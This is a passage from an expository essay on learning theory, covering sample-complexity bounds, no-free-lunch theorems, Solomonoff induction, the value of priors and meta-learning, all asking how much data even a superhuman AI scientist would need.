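In the general case, the labels may be noisy and the true rule may lie outside the class. The learner then aims to come within $\epsilon$ of the best rule in the class, and the number of examples it needs is of order

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The square appears for the same reason as in coin tossing. When no rule fits perfectly, one counterexample isn't enough to eliminate a rule, so the learner has to distinguish between rules with nearly equal error rates. Reducing the permitted error to a tenth takes 10 times as much data if some rule fits perfectly and 100 times as much if none does.

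A scientist may also have exact labels and still lack the right theory. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*. The number of examples needed depends on $K$, the largest number of cases on which two candidate rules disagree. If $K$ is infinite, the learner needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ examples, as it would with noisy labels. If $K$ is finite, their method needs roughly $K^{1/3}/\epsilon$ for a fixed VC dimension and confidence, while the best earlier guarantee was about $K/\epsilon$. They construct classes of rules for which no method can do much better.

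Their learner picks the candidate with the fewest errors but also memorises every case it has seen, and it uses the memorised label when the two disagree. The hard worlds in their proof contain many rare cases whose labels are slightly more likely to be "yes" or slightly more likely to be "no". Memorising one case gives the learner that case's label but very little evidence about which label is more likely for the others.

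Thinking of the right theory can therefore save a lot of data, even without a better statistical method. When labels are exact, adding the true rule to the class can reduce the data needed from the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ to the order of $1/\epsilon$, as long as the VC dimension stays about the same. With a permitted error of 1 per cent, this is a reduction by a factor of about 100.

### No learner succeeds in every world

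All these guarantees assume a class. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, proved in the 1990s, describe what happens without one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with someone who eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time, from the earlier mornings, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories and three mistakes in one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average.

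Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. By this standard, choosing the method that predicts best on held-out data is no better justified than choosing the one that predicts worst.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the conclusion depends on giving every history the same weight. Under equal weights, past mornings carry no information about future ones, so the theorem describes a world with nothing to learn. They see no reason to accept those weights, but they do accept a weaker result, that every method that works from data alone fails in some situation where another method succeeds.

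They answer the weaker result by arguing that most standard methods don't work from data alone. The user also supplies a model, meaning a hypothesis class or a prior, and good performance is guaranteed relative to that model. For any class of finite VC dimension, choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the data is provably better than choosing the one with the most. This doesn't show that the class suits the problem. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) adds that no class suits every problem, so no choice of class has an absolute justification.

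A superhuman scientist also needs assumptions. If it needs less data than people do, that will be partly because it starts from narrower assumptions that happen to be true. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out getting such assumptions from nothing, but they don't limit how narrow the assumptions can be.

### Does the worst case bind in one actual world?

A scientist works in a single world, which may be far from the worst one. When labels have no noise, the error in a single world can fall at one of Bousquet and colleagues' three rates (exponential, proportional to $1/n$ or arbitrarily slow). In the harmful-dose problem, if the threshold can be any real number, every method has some world in which its error falls no faster than $1/n$. If doses come only in whole milligrams, there is a method whose error falls exponentially in every world. The rates differ even though the VC dimension is 1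 in both cases.

Bousquet and colleagues explain this with a game. An opponent names a dose, and the learner predicts whether it is harmful. The opponent can then declare the prediction wrong, as long as some threshold still fits every answer so far, including this one. If thresholds can be any real number, the opponent can always name a dose between the highest safe one and the lowest harmful one, and so can force mistakes for ever. If thresholds must be whole milligrams, the learner can predict "safe" until the opponent declares some dose harmful. Only finitely many thresholds then remain, so the learner can make only finitely many more mistakes. Exponential learning is possible exactly when the opponent cannot force mistakes for ever.

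Learning can be arbitrarily slow when the opponent can also win a harder game, in which it names one case in the first round, two in the second and so on, and every way of labelling them remains open. The class of all possible rules on the real line is an example. Some method's error still falls to zero in every world, but no method can guarantee any particular speed. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) proves that the same three rates are the only ones for questions with any fixed number of possible answers.

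The error can fall exponentially with $n$, the number of examples, in every world, even if the worst-case error across worlds falls only as $1/n$. Suppose the learner's default guess about one dose is wrong, and that dose makes up a share $q$ of all cases. After $n$ examples, the expected error from this dose is $q(1-q)^n$. If $q$ is 1 per cent, the error is 0.37 per cent after 100 examples and about 0.00004 per cent after 1,000. But in the worst world for 1,000 examples, $q$ is 0.1 per cent and the error is 0.037 per cent, about 850 times as high. The PAC bound has to cover that world as well. It limits what a scientist can guarantee in advance, and the actual error may be far smaller.

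Some bounds do hold in a single world. Bousquet and colleagues cite a 1998 result by András Antos and Gábor Lugosi. For every $d$ there is a class of VC dimension $d$ in which every method has some fixed world where its error is at least about $d/(2n)$ for infinitely many sample sizes $n$. Noisy measurements often leave little room for improvement too. When a scientist fits a sum with $d$ weights by least squares, the standard method, the expected squared error is about $\sigma^2 d/n$ whatever the true weights are. The statistician Charles Stein discovered in the 1950s that with three or more weights, a learner can always do somewhat better by pulling its estimates towards a fixed guess. The gain is large only if the guess is close to the truth.

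Another way to avoid the worst case is to average over a prior. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Deep Learning*, Jeon and Van Roy (2022) define $H_\epsilon$ as the least information about the law needed to predict with an error of at most $\epsilon$, measured by KL divergence. They prove that the best learner needs between $H_\epsilon/\epsilon$ and about $2H_{\epsilon/2}/\epsilon$ observations to bring its average error down to $\epsilon$. Neither formula includes the size of the class of possible laws. If predicting well takes 1,000 nats of information about the law and the permitted error is 0.01 nats per prediction, the learner needs at least 100,000 observations.

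Worst-case bounds for neural networks are usually far above the amount of data the networks need in practice. Jeon, Zhu and Van Roy studied laws that are deep networks, with a prior under which a few units in each layer have most of the influence on the output. Apart from logarithmic factors, the data requirement grew in proportion to the number of layers and did not depend on the number of units per layer. In their experiments, a standard training method that also chose the network's width came close to the bound for an ideal learner.

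### Hidden structure

The curse of dimensionality is severe because the class includes laws in which every small region behaves independently of the rest. Few laws known to science are like that. *Minimax Additive Regression under Unknown Dependent Designs* (2026) covers laws that are sums of $d$ unknown smooth functions, each of a single input. The lower bound on the squared error is proportional to $d\,n^{-2b/(2b+1)}$, and a method achieves this rate as long as the number of inputs does not grow too fast. More inputs increase the error but do not change how fast it falls with more data. With $b = 1$ and 100 inputs, halving the squared error takes 2.8 times the data, compared with $2 \times 10^{15}$ times without the additive structure.

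The saving is similar if the law depends on only two of the 100 inputs. Once the learner knows which two, halving the error takes four times the data. There are only 4,950 possible pairs, so identifying the right one takes 12.3 bits.

Sometimes a scientist can find such structure by reasoning. The time a pendulum takes to swing might depend on its mass, its length, the strength of gravity and the width of the swing. But the formula must give a time in any system of units, so the mass drops out and the time equals $\sqrt{\text{length}/\text{gravity}}$ multiplied by an unknown function of the width. The scientist now has to learn a function of one input instead of four, and this step required no measurements. The argument assumes that nothing else, such as air resistance, matters, and only observations can check that.

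Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, argues that the limit on what a machine can learn comes from the information structure of the task, not from the model's size or the choice of algorithm. This is right about noise and about hypotheses that predict identical data, but it understates the learner's role elsewhere, because the learner chooses the class of laws to consider. Two scientists working with the same 100 input variables need very different amounts of data if only one has thought of the additive form. If no simple structure exists, though, even a better theorist can't find one, and the original rate applies.

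### Learners that change their own class

A self-improving AI system might enlarge its hypothesis class. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) show that such a system keeps its PAC guarantee if and only if the union of all the classes it could reach under its own rule for accepting changes has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each class separately is not enough. A class with a single hypothesis has a VC dimension of zero, but a system that can move through enough of these classes can end up with any hypothesis.

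The main example is a system that separates two groups with a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its score on the data it has. But a polynomial of high enough degree can fit any labels on any finite set of distinct points, so a perfect fit is no longer evidence that the polynomial will classify new points correctly. Neither a better training algorithm nor a faster computer restores the guarantee.

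Wang and colleagues propose two conditions for accepting a change. The error on separate validation data must fall by at least a fixed margin more than sampling error could explain, and the new class must stay within a pool whose VC dimension is capped to suit the amount of data. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least the margin. If the system starts with an error of 30 per cent, the best rule in the pool has an error of 10 per cent and the margin is one percentage point, the system can accept at most 20 changes. Further improvement would need a larger pool and more data to justify it.

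The theorem is narrower than its description as "destroying" learnability suggests. It assumes independent examples from a fixed source, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that very large neural networks often generalise well without any useful worst-case guarantee. A system can also still learn after losing the guarantee. In 1994 Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai proved that if a class is a countable union of classes with finite VC dimension, a learner can succeed with an amount of data that depends on the true rule. Polynomials of all degrees form such a union. A system that requires stronger evidence before accepting a higher degree will learn a cubic rule from roughly the data that a cubic requires, plus a modest amount for not knowing the degree, though it can't determine the total in advance.

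## How much data can a better prior save?

A learner that requires more evidence for a high-degree polynomial than for a low-degree one is in effect using a prior that gives more complicated curves less weight. A Bayesian learner weights all its candidates this way, and a short calculation gives the most it can lose by not knowing which one is true.

### The cost of not knowing the law

Suppose a learner predicts a series of outcomes one at a time by giving each possible outcome a probability. Its log loss on one prediction is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who gave rain an 80 per cent chance loses 0.32 bits if it rains and 2.32 bits if it stays dry. Someone who knows the true probabilities also has some log loss, because outcomes are partly random, so the useful measure is how much the learner's log loss exceeds that person's.

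A Bayesian learner predicts with a weighted average of its candidates. Let $x$ be the whole record of outcomes, $\mu(x)$ the probability that the true law gives to this record, $w$ the prior weight of the true law and $\xi(x)$ the probability that the learner gives to the record. Then

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(x) \;\ge\; w\,\mu(x),$$

$$\log_2\frac{1}{\xi(x)} \;\le\; \log_2\frac{1}{\mu(x)} + \log_2\frac{1}{w}.$$

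The first line holds because the true law is one of the terms in the sum, and the second follows by taking logarithms. The probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of its outcomes, each given the earlier ones, so $\log_2(1/\xi(x))$ is the learner's total log loss. This loss therefore exceeds the true law's by at most $\log_2(1/w)$.

Hutter (2007) stresses in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that the argument does not require independent outcomes. A learner with 1,000 equally likely candidates loses at most 10 bits more than someone who knew the law, whether it makes a hundred predictions or a billion. With a million candidates, the limit is 20 bits.

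How many observations a better prior saves depends on how much evidence each observation provides. Suppose a learner gives a coin a 999 in 1,000 chance of being fair and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being biased to land heads 80 per cent of the time. If the coin is biased, that hypothesis starts about 10 bits behind and gains 0.28 bits per toss on average, so the learner needs about 36 tosses to reach even odds. If the biased coin instead lands heads 51 per cent of the time, the learner needs about 34,500. Starting with even odds would save all of those tosses, though it improves the prior by the same 10 bits in both cases.

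### A prior over every computable law

In Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, the candidates include every law a computer program can express. Each law gets a prior weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of its shortest program. (No computer can carry out the method exactly, so it serves as an ideal.) Since $\log_2(1/w) = K$, the learner's total excess log loss is at most $K$ bits.

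If the data are binary and noiseless, the learner makes at most $K$ wrong guesses, because a wrong guess means it gave the actual outcome a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit to its log loss. No method can do much better than this on every law. For example, if a law produces a string of 1,000 bits followed by endless zeros, and all such strings are equally likely, any method gets about 500 of the first 1,000 bits wrong on average.

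For noisy data, Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, give a bound on the squared errors in the learner's probabilities. Summed over all predictions and all possible outcomes, the expected squared error is at most $K \ln 2$. With binary data, an error in the probability of "yes" comes with an equal and opposite error in the probability of "no", so each accounts for half the total:

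$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\,(p_t - \mu_t)^2 \;\le\; \frac{K \ln 2}{2}.$$

Here $p_t$ is the learner's probability of "yes" at time $t$ and $\mu_t$ is the true one. For a law with a 1,000-bit program, the limit is about 347. This allows the learner to be wrong by 10 percentage points on about 34,700 predictions, or by one percentage point on about 3.5 million. A short program therefore does not guarantee that a few thousand observations are enough.

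The main strength of Solomonoff's prior is its breadth. Suppose a rival learner uses some other prior, and a program of $L$ bits can compute its predictions. Solomonoff's prior then includes the rival as one of its candidates, with a weight of about $2^{-L}$ or more. By the same three-line argument, the Solomonoff learner's total log loss is at most about $L$ bits higher than the rival's, and Hutter points out that this holds even if the true law is uncomputable. But the gap can be that large, and a specialist who already knows the laws of a field may start thousands of bits ahead of a learner that only prefers short programs.

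### What the total leaves open

The bound limits the sum of the errors but not when they occur. A program that prints ones until its 1,048,576th symbol and zeros from then on is only slightly longer than one that prints ones forever, and their first million symbols are identical. Chernov and colleagues note that a list this broad rules out useful guarantees about any particular moment.

The guarantee is weaker for computable sequences without noise. According to Rathmanner and Hutter, the probability the learner gives to a wrong outcome at time $t$ falls below $1/t$ at all but a vanishing fraction of times. The exceptions cluster at times that are easy to describe. In Hutter's example, a Solomonoff learner that has seen the sun rise every day gives a higher probability to the sun not rising on day $2^{20}$ than on a typical nearby day. Independent repetitions of one experiment don't have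 this problem, because the law cannot change between them. The expected squared error at the $n$th repetition is then at most of order $K/n$.

The bound also doesn't specify how long the program has to be. The program has to generate the data the learner receives, and a learner with a camera receives pixels, not the positions of planets. Besides the law of motion, the program must therefore specify where the camera is, how its lens works, what is in front of it and how light falls on the scene. If the law takes 1,000 bits and the rest takes a million, the limit on the summed squared error rises from 347 to about 347,000.

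A long description does not always require many observations, though, because one observation can carry many bits. Chernov and colleagues give the example of a learner that sees the same picture again and again. The picture has 512 by 512 pixels with 24 bits of colour each, so its description can take about 6.3 million bits, and the original bound allows millions of errors. Any sensible learner expects the same picture after seeing it a few times. Their improved bound reflects this. After $l$ observations, the expected total of all later errors is at most about

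$$\big(K(\mu \mid \text{data so far}) + K(l)\big)\ln 2,$$

where the first term is the length of the shortest program for the law when the program can also read the data so far. The second is the length of the shortest program for the number $l$, which is small. Once the learner has seen the picture, the first term is close to zero.

A learner needs many observations to work out the description of the observer and the instruments if each observation is a yes-or-no answer, but far fewer if one photograph shows most of it. The photograph may still not reveal the law itself, because even a million-bit photograph of a still room contains very little information about how things move.

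### Favouring some laws disfavours others

Prior weights add up to 1, so at most $2^k$ laws can have a weight of $2^{-k}$ or more. For example, no prior can reduce the data needed to 10 bits or less for more than 1,024 laws. If a learner's prior reduces the data needed to discover one law, it must increase the data needed to discover others.

Suppose there are a million candidate laws and a scientist has a hunch that the true one is among a particular 1,000. The table gives the limit on the total excess log loss for different levels of confidence in the hunch.

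| Prior probability of the favoured 1,000 | Cost if the hunch is right | Cost if the hunch is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent (all laws equal) | 19.9 bits | 19.9 bits |
| 50 per cent | 11.0 bits | 20.9 bits |
| 99.9 per cent | 10.0 bits | 29.9 bits |
| 100 per cent | 10.0 bits | No limit |

Giving the hunch a 50 per cent prior saves 9 bits if it is right and adds one bit if it is wrong, so it helps on average if such hunches are right more than about one time in ten. Raising the prior from 50 to 99.9 per cent saves only one more bit if the hunch is right and adds nine more if it is wrong. A scientist can therefore get most of the benefit of a good hunch without being nearly certain of it. If the true law were equally likely to be any of the million, though, the hunch would be right only one time in 1,000, and the 50 per cent prior would add almost a bit on average.

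In the last row of the table, the laws outside the favoured group have a prior weight of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on the data, so no amount of data can raise a weight of zero. A prior can rule out a law this way by accident. Hutter considers a learner that treats every share of black ravens between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which gives zero weight to a share of exactly 1. After seeing 1,000 ravens out of a million, all black, the learner gives only a 0.1 per cent probability to the claim that all ravens are black. To be 99.9 per cent sure, it would have to see 999,000 of them. If it had put half its prior on "all ravens are black", 998 would have been enough, so the better prior reduces the data needed by a factor of about 1,000. If a learner with this better prior ever saw a white raven, its beliefs would become the same as if it had used the first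 prior.

A learner can also go wrong because none of its hypotheses is true. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only coins that land heads 40 or 70 per cent of the time. It becomes certain of 40 per cent, which is closer in KL divergence, and keeps losing about 0.03 bits more per toss than someone who knows the coin is fair. The excess is about 29 bits after 1,000 tosses and 29,000 after a million. Shalizi (2009) gives conditions under which a Bayesian learner's beliefs settle even when every hypothesis is false and the data have complicated dependencies, so a learner whose beliefs have settled may still need a new hypothesis.

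Treating all possibilities as equally likely is not neutral, because the result depends on how the learner describes them. If it records ravens as black or not black, and considers every possible split between the categories equally likely, it expects half of them to be black. If it records them as black, white or coloured, it expects a third to be black. Hutter considers it an advantage of Solomonoff's prior that simple changes of description like this one alter its weights by at most a constant factor.

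### When the prior is exactly right

In 1994, the computer scientists David Haussler, Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire worked out how well a learner does on average if its prior is exactly right, meaning that the true rule is drawn at random with the same probabilities the learner assigns. They studied yes-or-no rules without noise.

The learner's expected number of mistakes is then at most half the information, in bits, that the labels carry about the rule. If the learner gives the less likely label probability $p$, it makes a mistake with probability $p$, and the label provides $H(p)$ bits, which is at least $2p$. With 1,000 equally likely rules, the labels carry at most 10 bits about the rule, so the learner makes at most five mistakes on average, however many cases it sees.

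For an infinite class of VC dimension $d$, they showed that the chance of a mistake on the $m$th case is at most $d/m$ for every correct prior. A correct prior may not do much better than this bound. Take rules that answer "yes" when a weighted sum of $d$ features is positive, and suppose that every direction is equally likely for both the cases and the weights. Manfred Opper and Haussler calculated that the best learner's chance of a mistake is about $0.44d/m$. With 1,000 features, reducing this to 1 per cent takes about 44,000 examples, compared with 100,000 under the general bound. The prior is correct, but it saves only about half the data because it spreads its probability over all directions. If a prior correctly ruled out all but 1,000 directions, the learner would make about five mistakes in total.

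Haussler, Kearns and Schapire also considered a learner with the wrong prior. Their limit on its expected number of mistakes includes the KL divergence of the true prior from the assumed one, so the limit can be very high. But if the class has a finite VC dimension $d$ and the prior gives some weight to every possible pattern of labels, the chance of a mistake on the $m$th case is at most about $(2d/m)\ln(m/d)$, however bad the prior is. This is because, without noise, a single counterexample eliminates a false rule, even one the learner strongly believed. With noisy data, the learner has to accumulate enough evidence to outweigh its wrong beliefs.

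### Unknown constants

Most scientific laws contain constants that can take any value in a range. A smooth prior gives zero weight to each exact value, so $\log_2(1/w)$ is infinite and the simple bound says nothing. Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, worked out what replaces it. For a law with $d$ unknown constants and $n$ independent observations, the expected total excess log loss approaches

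$$\frac{d}{2}\log_2 n + c,$$

where $c$ depends on the prior and on how sensitive the data are to the constants, but not on $n$.

Hutter explains where the logarithm comes from. After $n$ observations, the data typically fix a constant to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The learner can't distinguish values within that range, so they act like a single candidate with prior weight proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The excess is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits plus a fixed amount, and $d$ times as much for $d$ constants. For a fair coin and a learner that initially treats every bias as equally likely, the excess is about 3.9 bits after 1,000 tosses and 8.9 bits after a million. *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) proves a comparable result for observations that depend on earlier ones and whose distribution may change over time.

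A better prior for the constants changes only $c$. If its density is ten times as high near the true value, the learner makes a one-time saving of $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. Merhav and Feder conclude in *Universal Prediction* (1998) that the choice of prior is not crucial for laws of this type, as long as it gives reasonable weight to every value.

No other prediction method does much better. Rissanen (1984), in *Universal Coding, Information, Prediction, and Estimation*, proved a lower bound of essentially $(d/2)\log_2 n$ for all values of the constants except a set whose volume shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Merhav and Feder (1995), in *A strong version of the redundancy-capacity theorem of universal coding*, extended this result to much more general classes of laws.

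Feder and Merhav (1998), in *Hierarchical Universal Coding*, later found a short proof for any prior. Let $Q(x)$ be the probability that a rival method gives to a record, $w(\theta)$ the Bayesian learner's prior for the constants $\theta$, and $s(\theta)$ the number of bits by which the rival beats the Bayesian on average when the true constants are $\theta$. The rival's probabilities add up to at most 1, so

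$$1 \;\ge\; \sum_x \xi(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{\xi(x)} \;=\; \int w(\theta)\; \mathbb{E}_\theta\!\left[\frac{Q(x)}{\xi(x)}\right] d\theta \;\ge\; \int w(\theta)\, 2^{s(\theta)}\, d\theta .$$

The last step uses the fact that the average of $2^s$ is at least 2 raised to the average of $s$. If the average of $2^{s(\theta)}$ over the prior is at most 1, then $s(\theta)$ can reach 10 bits on at most 1/1,024 of the prior. A rival method can therefore beat the Bayesian by a wide margin only on a set of constants that the prior made very unlikely. *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* (2026) adds that for almost every value of the constants, the rival's lead on the actual record also stays finite, however long the record gets.

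"Almost all" allows some important exceptions. A learner that puts half its prior on the coin being exactly fair loses at most one bit in total if the coin is fair, instead of 8.9 bits after a million tosses. A prior can likewise limit the loss to a fixed, somewhat larger number of bits for any constant that a short program can compute, such as one sixth or $\pi$. For many constants in physics, no such program is known. Physicists can't calculate the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, so they have to measure it.

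The formula fits the fourfold rule for noisy measurements, in which each further binary digit of a constant takes about four times as much data, because quadrupling $n$ raises $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ by exactly one bit. A good prior, such as the one equivalent to 2,500 coin tosses, gives the learner only a head start. With that prior, the next binary digit takes 7,500 real tosses, the one after that takes another 30,000, and gaining ten digits in all takes about 2.6 billion.

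### Finding the form and measuring the constants

A law has a form, such as "the force falls with the square of the distance", and constants, such as the strength of gravity. A prior can help much more with the form. Feder and Merhav studied learners that know neither the form nor the constants. If the data can reliably identify the form, the lowest excess log loss that any method can achieve for most laws of most forms is approximately

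$$\log_2\frac{1}{\pi} + \text{the cost of the constants in the true form},$$

where $\pi$ is the prior weight of that form.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely forms and the true one has three constants. Learning the form adds 10 bits to the loss. Leaving aside the fixed term $c$, learning the constants has added about 20 bits by 10,000 observations and 30 by a million. The constants keep adding to the loss for as long as the learner needs more precision, whereas the form adds to it only once.

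A learner that knows the form also knows which constants it doesn't have to measure. If it instead used one general formula with 50 constants to cover all 1,000 forms, the constants alone would take about 332 bits after 10,000 observations. It would also need about 17 times as much data to predict with a given accuracy, since the excess loss per prediction is roughly proportional to the number of constants divided by $n$.

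Scientists often suspect that most possible effects are zero but don't know which ones. With 1,000 possible effects and 10,000 observations, measuring every effect takes about 6,600 bits. If only five effects are real, measuring those takes about 33 bits, and finding out which five they are takes another 43. *Horseshoe Priors and MDP* (2026) analyses a prior that achieves this kind of saving. It puts most of its weight near zero but leaves enough on large values for real effects to stand out, so the learner needs bits mainly for the effects that exist.

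Theory can also remove the need to measure a constant separately. James Clerk Maxwell's equations let physicists calculate the speed of light from electrical and magnetic measurements. A superhuman theorist might find more such connections, each saving all the data needed to measure a constant independently, but would still have to measure the remaining constants.

### Does nature favour short programs?

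How much data Solomonoff's prior saves depends on whether the true laws have short programs, and a program's length depends on the programming language. If a program of $c$ bits can translate one language into another, a law's length differs by at most $c$ bits between them. This difference doesn't grow with the number of predictions, so it becomes negligible over an unlimited run, but it can matter a great deal when there is little data. If the law takes 1,000 bits and the translator 5,000, the choice of language can matter more than the length of the law. Someone could even design a language in which a bizarre law takes only a few bits.

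Hutter accepts that predictions from records shorter than a typical translator can be arbitrary. He proposes giving the learner all existing scientific knowledge before the new data. The combined record is then so long that all reasonable languages should lead to similar predictions. Zenil and colleagues add that estimates of complexity from small programs generally agree across "natural" reference machines. Both replies depend on a judgement about which languages are reasonable or natural. Under Hutter's proposal, much of the saving also comes from old data, so a learned prior might provide the same saving.

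The mathematical part of the case for favouring short programs is weaker than it looks. Only finitely many laws can have a prior weight above any given level, so every prior over an infinite list must eventually give long programs very little weight. But it need not give a 100-bit law more weight than a 200-bit one.

A better argument is that a preference for short programs penalises theories adjusted to fit the data. The drift in Mercury's orbit raises the question of whether old evidence can support a new theory. Hutter answers that a theory's prior weight depends only on the length of its program, not on when anyone thought of it. If a theory reproduces the drift only because its author inserted a 20-bit correction, the extra program length cancels the 20 bits of evidence from the drift. A theory that implies the drift without a correction keeps all 20 bits.

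Physics also provides some empirical support for favoring simple theories, since a few short equations predict a wide range of measurements. But people may have found short laws because those are the easiest to find, and many long ones may be undiscovered. Using the past success of simple theories to justify induction is also circular, because it assumes that the future will resemble the past.

Hutter's own defence of the method is a bound that holds for every computable law, whether or not nature favours short programs. The defence is sound, but the bound weakens as the program for the law gets longer, so it guarantees no saving in a field where the shortest programs are long. The human genome has about three billion letters, each carrying at most two bits, and it records a long series of evolutionary accidents. To the extent that those accidents were random, no short program generates them,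 and even a learner with the right laws of physics and chemistry would have to read the letters.

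## Can experience of other problems replace new data?

A learner that knows the right laws of physics and chemistry still has to read its first genome letter by letter, but it needs much less data for a second, related genome. Where the human and chimpanzee genomes line up, they differ at only about 1.2 per cent of letters, so a learner that already has the chimpanzee genome needs at most about 0.11 bits per letter to work out the human one there, instead of up to two. The first genome acts as a prior for the second, and it narrows the possibilities much more than a preference for short programs does.

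Meta-learning means using data from many earlier tasks to learn a prior or representation for new ones. Jonathan Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) set out the standard framework. Each task comes at random from a fixed probability distribution called the environment. The learner doesn't know this distribution, but it uses data from each of several tasks to choose a hypothesis class that works well on average across the environment. In Bayesian terms, the environment is the correct prior for the next task and the earlier tasks are a sample from it, so the learner can estimate its prior from data.

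### Which errors more tasks can remove

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, split the average log loss of the best possible learner into three parts. Suppose there are $M$ tasks with $n$ observations each. Let $\psi$ be what the tasks have in common, $\theta_i$ the law of task $i$, $D_i$ the data from that task and $D$ all the data together. The average loss per observation is then

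$$\underbrace{\frac{H(D \mid \theta_1,\dots,\theta_M)}{Mn}}_{\text{irreducible}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{I(D;\psi)}{Mn}}_{\text{meta-learning}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{I(D_i;\theta_i \mid \psi)}{n}}_{\text{intra-task}} .$$

The irreducible part of the error comes from noise. The meta-learning part comes from not yet knowing what the tasks have in common. Every observation from every task helps the learner find this out, so this part, averaged over observations, shrinks towards zero as tasks accumulate. The intra-task part is the error that a learner who already knew everything the tasks share would still make while learning what is peculiar to one task. Only observations from that task reduce it. More tasks can therefore remove only the meta-learning part, so experience of other tasks saves a lot of new data only if most of what the learner doesn't know is common to many tasks.

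Jeon and colleagues apply this to language models by treating each document as a task. Suppose every document comes from one of $N$ sources, and the model has learned all of them from its training documents. For a new document, the model only has to identify the source, so the intra-task error is at most $\log_2 N$ bits in total, however complicated each source is.

Jeon and colleagues support this picture by citing a 2022 experiment in which Min and colleagues gave language models a few worked examples of a task with randomly scrambled answers. The models did only slightly worse than with correct answers, which suggests that the examples mainly helped them recognise a familiar task. If so, a model's success after a handful of examples isn't good evidence that it could learn an unfamiliar task as quickly.

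### A prior worth ten observations

Suppose a laboratory measures how strongly different compounds bind to a protein. The true values for a family of related compounds follow a bell curve around the family average with variance $t^2$, and each measurement has noise with variance 1. If the laboratory knows the family average and $t^2$, its best estimate for a new compound after $m$ measurements has an error variance of

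$$\frac{1}{1/t^2 + m}.$$

The prior counts for as much as $1/t^2$ measurements. If $t^2$ is 0.1, it is worth ten.

| Target error variance | Measurements without the prior | Measurements with the prior | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 100 per cent |
| 0.05 | 20 | 10 | 50 per cent |
| 0.01 | 100 | 90 | 10 per cent |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 990 | 1 per cent |

The prior always saves ten measurements, which is a large share of the number needed for a rough value but a tiny share of the number needed for a precise one.

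In practice the laboratory has to estimate the family average from earlier compounds, but it doesn't need many. Suppose it measures the new compound ten times. If it has also measured ten earlier compounds ten times each, the error variance is about 0.055. With 100 earlier compounds it is 0.0505, and with infinitely many it is 0.05.

Konobeev, Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2021), in *A Distribution-Dependent Analysis of Meta-Learning*, proved that no method can get past this kind of limit. In their setting, each task's law is a weighted sum of $d$ quantities, the weights vary between tasks with variance $t^2$ around an unknown centre, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, then even with infinitely many earlier tasks, the expected squared error beyond the noise is at least

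$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m/d + \sigma^2/t^2}.$$

With $d = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, this is the laboratory's formula. With ten weights and the same variances, the prior provides as much information as 100 observations, or ten per weight. The help from earlier tasks has a fixed limit unless $t^2$ is zero. In that case, the tasks are identical and the learner needs no new data.

They also showed that a simple method comes within a constant factor of the best possible error. The method estimates the centre from all the tasks and pulls the estimate for the new task towards it, more strongly when $t^2$ is small. A superintelligence with the same data and the same description of the tasks would have little room to improve on it. They also tried methods of this type on exam results from 139 schools, learning the prior from up to 100 schools and treating the other 39 as new tasks. The methods predicted pupils'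 scores better than ordinary regression did.

A better description of the tasks could still help a lot, because $t^2$ measures only the variation that the learner can't explain in advance. Suppose a chemist notices that the position of one atom accounts for 90 per cent of the variance within the family. The unexplained variance falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the prior is now worth 100 measurements instead of ten. A superhuman learner might find many such regularities in existing data, and each would make the prior worth more measurements. But there is usually some variation left that the learner can't predict without measuring the new compound.

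### Why the theorems seem to disagree

Some results make earlier tasks look almost worthless. Lucas, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical bounds on estimation error for meta-learning*, also studied weighted sums of $d$ quantities, but they considered the worst case over all sets of tasks whose weights, as a vector, have length at most 1. With $M$ earlier tasks of $n$ observations each and $m$ observations of the new task, the squared error in the weights is at least of order

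$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{2^{-d}\,nM + m}.$$

In this formula, an earlier observation counts for $2^{-d}$ of a new one. Matching one new observation takes 1,024 earlier ones with ten weights and about a million with 20. Earlier observations count for so little because the number of clearly different tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights, and the learner needs enough earlier tasks to cover them all.

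Lucas and colleagues also show that unlimited data on the wrong tasks is not enough to learn a new one. Suppose there are 1,024 possible tasks, the learner knows 512 of them perfectly, and the new task is one of the others. Its experience has cut the uncertainty about the new task from 10 bits to 9, and the remaining 9 bits can only come from new observations.

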